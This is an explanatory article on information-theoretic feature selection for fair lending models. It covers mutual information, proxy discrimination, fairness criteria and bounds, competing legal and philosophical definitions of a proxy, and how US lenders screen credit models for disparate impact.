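# Information-theoretic feature selection for fair decisions

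## Features, protected attributes and mutual information

Information-theoretic feature selection for fair decisions is a family of methods for choosing which facts about a person a model may use when its predictions help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. The methods estimate, in bits, how much each candidate input reveals about the outcome to be predicted and how much it reveals about a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the decision should not depend. They keep inputs that reveal a lot about the outcome and little about the characteristic. The mathematics comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to study communication. The methods apply it to a goal taken from anti-discrimination law and algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning research that studies how automated decisions treat different groups.

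### A loan decision

Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers and wants a model to help it choose whom to lend to next. The *features*, X, are the facts about each borrower that the bank feeds into the model, such as income, length of employment and address. X can denote a single feature or the whole set. The *label*, Y, is the recorded outcome, either repayment (Y = 1) or default (Y = 0). The *decision*, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), is the model's output for a new applicant, either approve or reject. The *protected attribute*, A, is the characteristic that the decision should not depend on. The textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the categories that United States law protects.

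If a wrongful approval and a wrongful rejection cost the bank the same, the rule with the fewest errors is to approve an applicant when the probability of repayment, given the features, exceeds one half. A bank that loses more on a default than it gains on a good loan will set the cutoff higher. Either way, the rule turns a probability into a yes or a no, so two applicants with modestly different probabilities get opposite decisions if the cutoff lies between them.

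Feature selection means keeping some features and discarding the rest. Engineers usually do it to make models simpler, faster to train and less likely to fit noise. Fair feature selection may also discard a feature because of what it reveals about the protected attribute A.

The simplest policy is to leave out A and keep every other feature, but this often achieves little. In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) give the standard example, in which a lender ignores race but its model uses addresses, and people of one race live mostly in one area. The model's decisions can then differ by race even though race was never an input. This is called the red-lining effect, after the red lines once drawn on maps around neighbourhoods where many members of minorities lived. A feature or set of features that can stand in for A is called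 a *proxy*, though authors disagree about exactly what counts as one.

The problem can arise even when no single feature is strongly linked to A. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. One visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such features, and together they can predict sex fairly well. If the bank deletes A from a data set that rich, the new model may reconstruct it from the remaining columns and compute roughly the same function as the old one.

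### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much a feature reveals about A, one needs a measure of uncertainty. The *entropy* of A is the uncertainty of an observer who knows nothing about a person except the sizes of the groups:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum runs over the groups, and p(a) is each group's share of the population. With two groups of equal size the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With an 80/20 split it falls to 0.722 bits, and if everyone belongs to the same group it is zero. The *conditional entropy* H(A|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer has seen X:

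H(A|X) = −Σ p(x,a) log₂ p(a|x)

*Mutual information* is the drop from one to the other:

I(X;A) = H(A) − H(A|X) = Σ p(x,a) log₂ [ p(x,a) / (p(x) p(a)) ]

The mutual information between a feature X and a protected attribute A is the average number of bits of information an observer gains about A by learning X. It is never negative, never exceeds the entropy H(A), and equals zero exactly when X and A are independent. It is symmetric, so A provides as much information about X as X does about A. Some authors use natural logarithms and measure it in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

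Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021) point out in *INFOFAIR* that mutual information captures non-linear as well as linear dependence, whereas the more familiar correlation coefficient captures only linear dependence. Suppose everyone in one group is 40 years old, and an equally large second group is half 30-year-olds and half 50-year-olds. Both groups have a mean age of 40, so the correlation between age and group is zero, and a bank that screened its features by correlation would pass age as harmless. But an applicant's age determines their group, so the mutual information I(X;A) is one bit.

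Unlike correlation, mutual information has no sign. If two groups of equal size swapped their approval rates, I(Ŷ;A) would stay the same, so an auditor has to look at the rates to see which group fares worse.

*Conditional mutual information* measures what X reveals about A to someone who already knows Y:

I(X;A|Y) = H(A|Y) − H(A|X,Y)

To condition on repayment, one computes the mutual information separately among people who repaid and people who defaulted, then averages the two figures, weighting each by the size of its class. Conditioning can lower or raise the information between two variables. A table in Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, illustrates a rise. In it, 10 of 50 women and 15 of 75 men have high incomes. The rate is 20% in both groups, so income and sex share no information. When the same people are split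 by employment sector, 9 of 29 women and 3 of 33 men have high incomes in one sector, compared with 1 of 21 women and 12 of 42 men in the other. These differences run in opposite directions and cancel when the sectors are combined, but within sectors income and sex share about 0.06 bits.

### Two fairness criteria in bits

*Demographic parity* requires that decisions be independent of the protected attribute. For the bank, this means approving the same share of applicants in every group. The difference between two groups' approval rates, in percentage points, is the *approval gap*, and demographic parity holds when it is zero. Because mutual information vanishes exactly under independence, Kang and colleagues can state the criterion as a single equation:

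I(Ŷ;A) = 0

*Equalized odds* requires independence among people with the same label. Applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and so must applicants who would default. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, where the criterion goes by the name "separation", gives the corresponding condition:

I(Ŷ;A|Y) = 0

When groups repay at different rates, a model can satisfy equalized odds without satisfying demographic parity. A model that never errs, so that Ŷ = Y, satisfies equalized odds because in every group, everyone who repays gets a loan and no one who defaults does. It satisfies demographic parity only if the groups repay at equal rates. A bank that approved a random 30% of each group would satisfy both criteria, but its decisions would be no better than chance at identifying who will repay. Neither criterion guarantees a useful model,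 so a feature selection method has to account for predictive value separately.

Other fairness criteria can also be written as conditions on mutual information. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, write equal opportunity, which applies the equal-odds requirement only to people with a favourable label, as I(Ŷ;A|Y=1) = 0. They express equal accuracy across groups as a condition on the mutual information between A and a variable that records whether the decision was correct. They warn that raw values are not comparable across criteria, so a 0.02-bit violation of one is not necessarily as bad as a 0.02-bit violation of another.

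A can also combine several attributes. Kang and colleagues describe a hiring process that makes offers to men and women at equal rates, and to two racial groups at equal rates, but men of one race and women of the other receive fewer offers than everyone else. Checking sex and race separately doesn't reveal this disparity, but if A is the pair (sex, race), it shows up as a positive I(Ŷ;A). If Ŷ is independent of the pair, it is also independent of each attribute alone.

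### The neighbourhood example

An example with made-up numbers shows how a proxy works and why mutual information and approval rates need to be examined separately. A town has two groups of equal size. In area 1 live 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, and everyone else lives in area 2. Repayment depends only on area, with 60% of applicants from area 1 repaying and 40% of those from area 2. The bank does not record group membership, and area is the only feature it has. The counts for every 100 applicants from each group are as follows.

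| | Area 1, repay | Area 1, default | Area 2, repay | Area 2, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 48 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| Group 2 | 12 | 8 | 32 | 48 |

In group 1, 48 + 8 = 56 applicants repay. In group 2, 12 + 32 = 44 do. The repayment rates differ by 12 percentage points.

The most accurate rule approves an applicant when the probability of repayment exceeds one half. That probability is 60% in area 1 and 40% in area 2, so the bank approves everyone from area 1 and rejects everyone from area 2. Its decisions are correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% if it knew nothing about the applicants. It approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, a gap of 60 percentage points, which is five times the gap in repayment.

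Half of all applicants repay, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing the area turns this even chance into a 60/40 chance, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits, so I(X;Y) is about 0.029 bits. The groups are equally large, so H(A) is also 1 bit. Knowing the area turns that even chance into an 80/20 chance, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so I(X;A) is about 0.278 bits. Area therefore carries nearly ten times as much information about group as about repayment. The label carries very little information about group, since I(Y;A) is about 0.010 bits.

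Equalized odds fails here too. Among people who would repay, the bank approves 86% of group 1 (48 of 56) and 27% of group 2 (12 of 44). Among those who would default, it approves 73% of group 1 and 14% of group 2. I(Ŷ;A|Y) is about 0.268 bits.

A policy of leaving out A has no effect in this town, because the bank would make the same decisions if it recorded group membership and gave it to the model. Within each area the two groups repay at the same rate, so I(Y;A|X) = 0, and the most accurate rule using both area and group is the same as the most accurate rule using area alone.

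### Amplification

A model shows *amplification* when the groups differ more in the decisions than in the labels, as they do here. In this case, the cutoff causes it. The share of people living in area 1 differs by 60 points between the groups, and repayment differs by 20 points between the areas, so the repayment gap between the groups is 20% of 60 points, or 12 points. The rule approves everyone in the area where 60% repay and no one in the area where 40% repay. Approval therefore differs by 100 points between the areas and by the full 60 points between the groups. As long as the two areas' repayment rates fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, amplification is greater when the areas differ less in repayment. Rates of 51% and 49% would produce the same 60-point approval gap between the groups from a repayment gap of only 1.2 points.

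The bank could avoid amplifying the repayment gap by approving a random 60% of applicants from area 1 and a random 40% from area 2. The approval gap would then be 12 points, the same as the repayment gap, but accuracy would fall from 60% to 52%.

Real data show the same pattern, though less starkly. Kamishima and colleagues report an earlier analysis by Calders and Verwer, which used 16,281 census records to predict whether a person's income was high. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 19 points. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, widened the gap to about 34 points in its predictions when sex was among its inputs. Removing sex reduced the gap to 28 points, still well above the gap in the data. Kamishima and colleagues attribute most of the widening to learning algorithms favouring simple patterns. High-earning women were rare in the records,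 and a classifier that discards infrequent patterns in order to generalise will tend to misclassify them.

Amplification can occur even when the training data has no disparity. Liu and colleagues construct a data set of two women and two men, with one high earner of each sex. The high-earning woman has a high performance rating and the other three people have low ones. A model that predicts high income from a high rating is right about three of the four people, but it predicts high income for half the women and none of the men, a gap of 50 percentage points where the data has none. The example shows that this can happen, not how often it does. Liu and colleagues also prove that a model that makes no errors has exactly the disparity of its training data, but that the data's disparity does not determine the disparity of a model that makes errors.

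### A ceiling on disparity

If the disparity of the labels does not determine the disparity of the decisions, perhaps the information in the features does. Part of the answer is a standard theorem, the *data-processing inequality*. When a decision uses only X,

I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(X;A)

No calculation on X can produce information about A that X did not already contain. The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that X and Ŷ jointly carry about A in either order:

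I(X,Ŷ;A) = I(X;A) + I(Ŷ;A|X)

I(X,Ŷ;A) = I(Ŷ;A) + I(X;A|Ŷ)

Since the decision depends only on X, or on X and a random draw unrelated to A, it adds no information about A once X is known, and I(Ŷ;A|X) = 0. The term I(X;A|Ŷ) cannot be negative, so I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(X;A). This requires X to include everything the decision uses. In a model with forty features, the upper bound is the mutual information between A and all forty together, and the decision can exceed the value for any single feature.

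In the neighbourhood example, I(Ŷ;A) reaches its upper limit, I(X;A), at 0.278 bits, because the bank approves exactly those applicants who live in area 1. The inequality also allows I(Ŷ;A) to be smaller. If the repayment rate in area 2 rises from 40% to 51% and nothing else changes, both areas exceed the cutoff, the bank approves everybody, and the approval gap is zero. If the rate then falls to 49%, the gap returns to 60 points. I(X;A) stays at 0.278 bits throughout because it depends only on where people live. It limits how large the disparity can be, but the actual disparity depends on how the features relate to the label and where the bank sets its cutoff, neither of which affects I(X;A).

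There is a further complication, which is that the inequality limits bits, while regulators and applicants care about approval rates. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, observe that researchers had often cited the data-processing inequality as a reason to expect smaller approval gaps, although "this fact alone implies nothing about statistical parity", their term for the approval gap. They supply the missing step. For two groups, and any decision that uses only X, they prove that

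I(X;A) ≥ g(π, Δ)

where Δ is the approval gap, π is one group's share of the population, and g is a function that increases strictly with Δ. A limit on the information is therefore a limit on the gap, whatever model the bank goes on to train.

For two groups of equal size, the tightest version of the bound has g equal to 1 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + Δ)/2. At 0.278 bits, the largest possible gap is 60 points, the same as in the neighbourhood example. Even at 0.01 bits it is still nearly 12 points, and at 0.001 bits it is nearly 4. For small values, the largest possible gap shrinks only with the square root of the information, so a bank that wants to halve it has to cut the information to about a quarter.

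Xu proves a comparable result for equalized odds. It concerns the covariance, among people with the same label, between any bounded test an auditor might apply to the decisions and any bounded function of A. Averaged over labels and suitably scaled, this covariance is at most the square root of 2 × I(Ŷ;A|Y), with the information in nats. Like the bound on the approval gap, this one is useful mainly when the information is close to zero.

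### From training penalties to feature selection

Mutual information entered fairness research as a penalty on models during training. Kamishima, Akaho and Sakuma introduced a preliminary version in *Fairness-aware Learning through Regularization Approach* (2011) and refined it for logistic regression in the 2012 paper. Training minimises the prediction error plus a weighted estimate of I(Ŷ;A), and the weight sets how much accuracy the user will give up for independence. The 2012 paper also named I(X;A) "latent prejudice" but set it aside, arguing that few laws require its removal. Work on choosing the features themselves began with which features people consider fair to use. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 100 American crowd workers which of nine features were fair to use in predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The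 number of prior offences was acceptable to 95% of them, and race to 21%. The researchers then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible subsets of the features. The most accurate classifier reached 68.1% accuracy, while the one ranked fairest by the workers' answers used only prior offences and reached 63.0%. The same team continued this work in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018). Later research used statistical measures instead of surveys. In *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Galhotra and Sattigeri choose features by testing for conditional independence, which is equivalent to testing whether a conditional mutual information is zero. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021), Khodadadian and colleagues give every feature one score for its contribution to accuracy and another for its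 contribution to discrimination, both computed from the joint distribution of the data without using a particular classifier. Researchers have also continued to develop penalties. Monnier and colleagues extend the 2012 version to several attributes at once and to decisions with more than two outcomes, and Xu penalises I(Ŷ;A|Y) directly.

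## What counts as a proxy, and how lenders screen for one

Before a lender can remove proxies from a model, it has to decide which meaning of "proxy" to use. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares two sentences. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is a claim about where people live, while "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is about a particular model. A lender could accept the first claim and still deny the second.

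Much of the disagreement about what counts as a proxy comes from confusing three questions. The first is *capacity*, or how well someone who knew only the feature X could infer a person's group. This depends on the population, not on any model. The second is *use*, or whether the model relies on the feature's ability to stand in for the group. The third is the *source* of the feature's predictive value, or whether X predicts the label Y because it measures something relevant to repayment or only because it tracks the protected attribute A.

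In the neighbourhood example, area has a lot of capacity, and the bank bases every decision on it. But repayment differs between the areas just as much within each group as overall, so area would predict repayment even if everyone belonged to the same group. Whether the bank is using a proxy therefore depends on whether a proxy is any high-capacity feature that the bank relies on, or only one that predicts repayment because of group membership.

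### Capacity

Tschantz treats capacity as a matter of degree and as the one element every proxy must have. But nearly every feature has some capacity, and there are many measures of association, so an auditor who tries enough of them could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature of being a proxy. Tschantz suggests that auditors concentrate on the features with the most capacity, or on those that also meet other parts of the definition.

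Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, adopt the division into capacity and use. They define proxy capacity as the extent to which one can recreate A from the feature, and illustrate it with the Adult data set, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Of the six features they score against sex, the person's role in the household has the highest mutual information, at 0.39 bits. The total uncertainty about sex in these data is 0.92 bits, so household role looks like a middling proxy.

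The score averages over all the roles, so it hides how uneven the link between role and sex is. Of the 19,716 people with the role "husband", one is female, and of the 2,331 with the role "wife", three are male. Those two roles cover 45% of the records, and for those people the feature predicts sex almost perfectly. It is a much weaker predictor for the others. People living outside a family, for instance, are 47% female. Weerts and colleagues recommend looking at the counts as well as the score.

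They call household role a simple proxy because it reveals the group by itself. A *complex proxy* is a set of features that reveal the group when combined. Their example is a boys' school that later began admitting girls. Anyone who attended the school and is old enough to have left before the change must be a man. Neither attendance nor age is enough alone, since many recent graduates are women and people of any age can be either sex.

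Lending data contain complex proxies too. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) reports that the legal scholar Talia Gillis trained a model to predict race from the variables in US mortgage records, and that these variables together predicted race better than ZIP code did. A bank that deleted only ZIP code from such records would still have a stronger proxy for race in the remaining variables.

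Some definitions of a proxy require more than association with the protected attribute, A. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, whose definition Weerts and colleagues discuss, count a feature as a proxy only if A is one of its causes. A feature that only shares a cause with A does not qualify, even though it may reveal A just as well.

### Use

A lender can hold data that reveal race without exploiting them. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, show this with an imaginary bank that serves four ZIP codes. Two of them, w1 and w2, are mostly white, and the other two, b1 and b2, are mostly Black. The bank might decide home loans in any of these ways:

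- It looks at race directly.
- It approves applicants from w1 and w2, so that ZIP code takes the place of race.
- It approves applicants from w1 and b1, which might be the suburbs. The bank could have inferred race from its data but did not.
- It favours w1 and w2, and masks this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and are less likely to take one up.

Offers have no association with race under either the suburban rule or the masked rule, so I(Ŷ;A) is zero and demographic parity holds. An auditor who sees only inputs and decisions will struggle to tell the two rules apart, but only the masked rule contains a step that sorts people by race. Datta and colleagues therefore look for proxies among a program's intermediate calculations, which requires access to its code.

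In their strict definition, the result of such a step, X, is a perfect proxy if X and A each determine the other. There must be functions f and g such that

Pr(A = f(X)) = Pr(X = g(A)) = 1

The step must also influence the decision, meaning that for at least one setting of the other inputs, changing the step's result changes the output. The suburban rule doesn't count as a proxy because prediction must work in both directions. ZIP code predicts race, but race does not predict whether someone lives in the suburbs. Datta and colleagues argue that if predicting race were enough, most machine-learned models would be using proxies, because a large enough set of inputs predicts nearly any protected attribute.

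They consider the perfect version too strong for practical use and treat it as a starting point. Even when a model meets it, a person has to judge whether the use is appropriate, and only inappropriate use counts as proxy discrimination. In 2017 they noted that US law did not treat hair style as a proxy for race, even where the two were highly correlated.

Weerts and colleagues describe a simpler check, in which the auditor changes the feature for one person, reruns the model and sees whether that person gets a worse result. This is easy with a household role but very hard with a photograph, because the auditor would need pairs of images that differ only in skin colour.

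Even with tabular data, whether a model uses a feature depends on what the auditor holds fixed. Suppose a hiring model gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing only the degree subject barely moves the score. But people who study computer science start programming earlier, so changing the degree subject also changes years of experience. On the broader view of Kilbertus and colleagues, the model therefore does use degree subject.

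### Where predictive value comes from

In 2007 the US Federal Reserve, at the direction of Congress, studied credit scores and discrimination by combining credit records with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. According to Kumar and colleagues, the Fed used the word "proxy" only for an item in a credit record whose predictive value comes "solely" from standing in for demographic groups. Such an item would predict nothing in a model that controlled for group or was fitted to a single group. The mutual information between the item X and the outcome Y, I(X;Y), would be positive, but I(X;Y|A), which conditions on group A, would be zero.

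Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, gives a hypothetical example that fits this definition. A bank predicts default from surname changes and the number of joint bank accounts, each of which explains half of the variation in default risk. When a statistician adds marital status, which US lending law protects, the two original features lose all their predictive power because they had only been identifying divorced applicants.

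It is seldom clear whether a real feature is a proxy. The Federal Reserve concluded that credit scores had a "differential effect" on groups but that the underlying credit characteristics were not proxies for race or ethnicity. Its test is easy to pass because a feature counts as a proxy only if its predictive value comes "solely" from its link to race or ethnicity. A feature that owed nine-tenths of its predictive value to race would still pass.

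Kumar and colleagues object that the definition requires an agreed way to measure how predictive a feature is. The Federal Reserve used linear models, where a coefficient can serve as the measure. More complicated models have several possible measures, and there is no consensus on which is right.

The choice can matter even in a case as simple as the neighbourhood example. The difference in repayment rates between the areas is 20 points both overall and within each group, so by that measure area loses none of its predictive value when group is controlled for. Measured in bits, it loses about a third, falling from I(X;Y) = 0.029 to I(X;Y|A) = 0.019, because someone who knows an applicant's group can already make a good guess at their area and so learns less from being told it. Yet group is related to repayment in this town only through area. A drop from I(X;Y) to I(X;Y|A) is therefore not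 enough to show that a feature works by tracking the group.

### Four cases

The table applies these definitions to four pairs that come up in lending. Answers marked "probably" are based on reasoning and would need data to confirm them.

| Feature and protected attribute | Capacity | Datta and colleagues' strict two-way test | Predicts within groups, so not a proxy for the Federal Reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|
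| Marital role and sex | Near-total for "husband" and "wife", weaker for other roles | Met, almost, among husbands and wives only | Probably |
| ZIP code and race | Depends on how segregated the area is | Depends on how the model groups ZIP codes | Yes |
| Length of credit history and age | A long history rules out youth; a short one proves little | Not met | Probably |
| Credit score and race | Partial; scores differ on average | Not met | Yes |

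Marital role has the greatest capacity of the four, but it fails the strict two-way test for a proxy across the whole population. About 40% of the men in the Adult data are not husbands, so a person's sex does not determine their role. The Federal Reserve's test might not count it as a proxy either, because "husband" also indicates that a man is married, which could predict repayment among men alone.

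Whether ZIP code counts as a proxy depends on whether the test is its capacity to reveal race or the source of its predictive power. It can reveal race very well in a segregated city, but it also reflects wealth and income, which predict repayment within every racial group.

A long credit history is better evidence that someone is older than a short one is that they are young. Nobody aged 25 has a 20-year credit history, but plenty of older people have short ones, including recent immigrants and people who have avoided debt. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) discusses the nearest precedent, *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), in which a man alleged age discrimination after his employer fired him because his pension was close to vesting. The US Supreme Court held that years of service were distinct from age, despite the correlation.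 It added that the case would be different if the employer had targeted pension status on the assumption that such workers were likely to be older. By the same reasoning, a lender that favours long credit histories is using a proxy for age if it does so to avoid young applicants, but not if it does so because long histories predict repayment, even if the model is identical in both cases.

The dispute about credit scores is mostly about why they are predictive. US car and home insurers also use credit information, and critics say it stands in for race and income. Prince and Schwarcz call this plausible on its face, but they think much of the evidence favours the explanation that credit information predicts insurance claims because it reflects how careful people are.

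A method that ranks features by I(X;A) measures only their capacity to reveal the protected attribute A. It would rank marital role lower even if the model did not rely on it or there was a good reason to include it. Also calculating I(X;Y|A), the information a feature gives about the outcome Y once A is known, provides some evidence about the source of the feature's predictive power, subject to the difficulty above. Use cannot be assessed until there is a model to inspect.

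### Why a model finds substitutes

Prince and Schwarcz use the term "proxy discrimination" only when a feature disadvantages a protected group and is useful at least partly for that reason. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. Membership would probably predict nothing in a model that controlled for genes, but controlling for race would leave its predictive power intact. So membership is a proxy for genetic risk but not, on this account, for race, even though Black customers bear most of the extra cost.

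Prince and Schwarcz's main argument is that a model's use of proxies is "virtually inevitable" when a law forbids the use of a trait that predicts the outcome in a way no permitted data capture more directly. Training searches for the combination of inputs that best predicts the label, regardless of why it works. If some combination of permitted inputs tracks the missing trait, including it improves the predictions, so training will tend to include it. If the obvious stand-ins are deleted, training will tend to find less obvious ones. An insurer's model without genetic tests or family history might use television viewing, spending habits and location data instead, and the substitutes get better as the amount of data grows.

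How long the problem lasts depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease, so no amount of other data will make it uninformative. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Careful driving is hard to measure, but devices that record sudden stops are starting to do so, and inferring sex improves a model's predictions less when the model has those records. Collecting more data helps even more when the relevant quantity is easy to record. If a job requires height, an employer's model may rely on proxies for sex until its data includes the applicants' heights.

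In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) objects to Prince and Schwarcz's account with the example of a bank whose algorithm has no data on race, uses ZIP code to predict repayment, and disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. ZIP code would still predict repayment after controlling for race, because it reflects wealth and income. Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that a proxy's predictive value come only from its link with race, so ZIP code would not count, although many people would regard it as the standard example of a proxy. Their own wording is "at least in part", which could make ZIP code a proxy, but then somebody has to measure that part, and the neighbourhood example shows how unreliable the measurement can be.

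"Inevitable" is also too strong a claim about every model. Training can only exploit substitutes that exist in the data. Weerts and colleagues point out that if other features are more informative, a model penalized for complexity may use those instead of the proxy. The argument also does not explain all disparities. In the neighbourhood example, group membership adds no information about repayment once the bank knows the area, so there is no missing information to replace, but the approval gap is still 60 points.

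Prince and Schwarcz admit that the account is also hard to apply. Women live longer than men partly for biological reasons, partly because they smoke and drink less, and partly for social reasons that nobody has measured well. A life insurance model that reconstructs sex from names or social media activity reflects all of these causes at once.

### Proxies as a moral category

Hellman doubts that any description of how features, groups and outcomes are related will settle what a proxy is. She sorts existing accounts by type, and classes Prince and Schwarcz's as statistical. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson's account is historical, and treats a feature as a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. The test under US constitutional law is intent. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, about 98% of whom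 were men at the time, would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women.

Each family of accounts handles some examples well and others badly. ZIP code is a proxy for race on the historical account but not the statistical one, while the genetic Facebook group is a proxy only on the statistical account. On the intentional account neither is a proxy, and machine-learned models almost never use proxies, because nobody instructs them to. Hellman sees no way to choose between these accounts as descriptions, because people use the word in all these ways. She argues that they usually want to know whether to treat the feature as if it were the protected attribute, and she calls a feature that deserves this treatment a *normative proxy*. To identify one, we need to know what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes and not others.

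In her view, discrimination occurs when a protected attribute causes worse treatment, whether or not anyone intends it, and the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. A feature is then a normative proxy if it causally connects the attribute to the decision and if excluding people based on it sends a similar message. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, meets both conditions. A preference for applicants whose parents did not attend college does not, even if a university adopts it to admit more Black and Latino students. ZIP code is a much closer call, but she considers it a plausible normative proxy for race because people still associate lending by neighbourhood with redlining.

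The verdicts depend on these premises, which she does not defend in the paper. Someone who thinks the law protects race because disadvantages accumulate, for example, would probably be stricter about ZIP code and less concerned about what excluding it expresses. Johnson believes a descriptive theory is possible, but Hellman replies that Johnson tests hers against intuitions about which cases seem morally dubious.

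Complex proxies are the larger problem for anyone screening a model. Several hundred browsing records together might identify race almost perfectly, but no one attaches social meaning to that combination, so it is unclear how it could be a normative proxy. Her approach is more useful for deciding what to do about a feature like ZIP code after a calculation has flagged it than for finding the features to flag.

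### How American lenders screen

US lenders have screened credit models for decades, mostly out of public view. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations about this work. Two legal ideas shape the screening. *Disparate treatment* means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group disproportionately and the lender cannot justify it by a business need.

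To avoid disparate treatment, reviewers check each feature individually. In a qualitative review, they look for protected characteristics and obvious stand-ins, and ask whether the feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. In a quantitative review, they look for features that are highly correlated with a protected characteristic. A former regulator said that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of features. Green features have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need further analysis, and red ones cannot be used in a model.

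The quantitative review tests capacity, but only for simple proxies, so it would miss the combination of school and age. The question about creditworthiness informally tests source, using the reviewer's intuition instead of the Federal Reserve's regressions.

Lenders then test their riskiest models, such as those that decide approvals and prices, for disparate impact. Their methods vary widely. One lawyer's institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. This check can detect whether a model amplifies a disparity, but not whether the labels already contain one.

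Except in mortgage lending, testers generally do not know applicants' race and have to estimate it, usually from surname and address. In a proxy screen, an estimate based on address can overstate how much a location feature reveals about race. Testing also tends to cover only race and sex. One engineer said that firms showed little interest in the other characteristics the law protects because regulators seemed satisfied.

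When a model shows too large a disparity, many lenders look for a *less discriminatory algorithm*, one that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most participants said their main method was *drop-one analysis*, in which they remove one feature, retrain the model, compare its accuracy and disparity with the original's, and repeat for the next feature. A few described much larger searches, where the firm builds thousands of candidate models with different designs and picks the fairest one whose performance is within 1 or 2% of the target.

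Adopting the alternative is a business decision, and some firms will accept no loss of performance. One vendor described modellers whose baseline model scored 0.50 on a standard measure and who would not consider an alternative that scored 0.49. The same vendor wondered why firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it, yet would not accept a similar loss to reduce disparity.

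Many lenders also keep demographic data away from the people who build the models. A separate team runs the fairness tests, and at some firms the modellers may not see the results. One engineer said that modellers would be told only that they had to change the model, not how. Lenders do this to avoid any suggestion that race influenced the design, but several participants called the arrangement a serious obstacle now that models are large and slow to rebuild. Some firms are relaxing it. One gives modellers an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, so that nobody can infer the demographic data by trial and error.

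This separation would complicate information-theoretic feature selection too. Scores such as those of Khodadadian and colleagues require data on the protected attribute, so at these firms only the testing team could compute them. A cautious lawyer might also consider a selection that used race data to be disparate treatment, even if the finished model did not use race. Many of the lenders in the study interpret the law as forbidding any use of data on protected attributes in development. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading but do not argue against it.

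Several participants no longer trust drop-one analysis. One engineer called it an "old school" method that "doesn't work anymore", and another said that the industry was moving away from it as models became more complex. An engineer whose firm had tried adversarial networks, which pit two models against each other during training, found them far more effective. Drop-one analysis can miss proxies when several features carry the same information about group, because removing any one of them leaves the rest. But the participants were giving professional opinions, and the study did not measure disparities before and after. It also included no one from smaller institutions or state regulators, and people describing their employer's compliance with the law have reasons to be careful what they say.

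### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in any kind of credit. Its implementing regulation, Regulation B, used to provide for disparate-impact claims, which had three stages. First, the challenger identified a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could then answer that the practice served a legitimate business need. If it did, the challenger could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need.

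By June 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the regulation, had finalised a rule removing disparate-impact liability from it. Black and colleagues explain that the rule changes the bureau's position but does not settle whether the Act itself prohibits disparate impact. Courts have consistently found that it does, though Kumar and colleagues noted in 2022 that the Supreme Court had never ruled on the question. Borrowers can still sue under the Act and argue that the statute covers disparate impact. Mortgage borrowers can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, where the Supreme Court has accepted such claims. Disparate treatment remains unlawful, so lenders still have a reason to keep protected characteristics and their obvious stand-ins out of their models.

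The practical effect may be larger than the legal one. Participants said they worried much more about regulators' examinations than about lawsuits, and one lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the rule, so some of the screening they describe may already have stopped.

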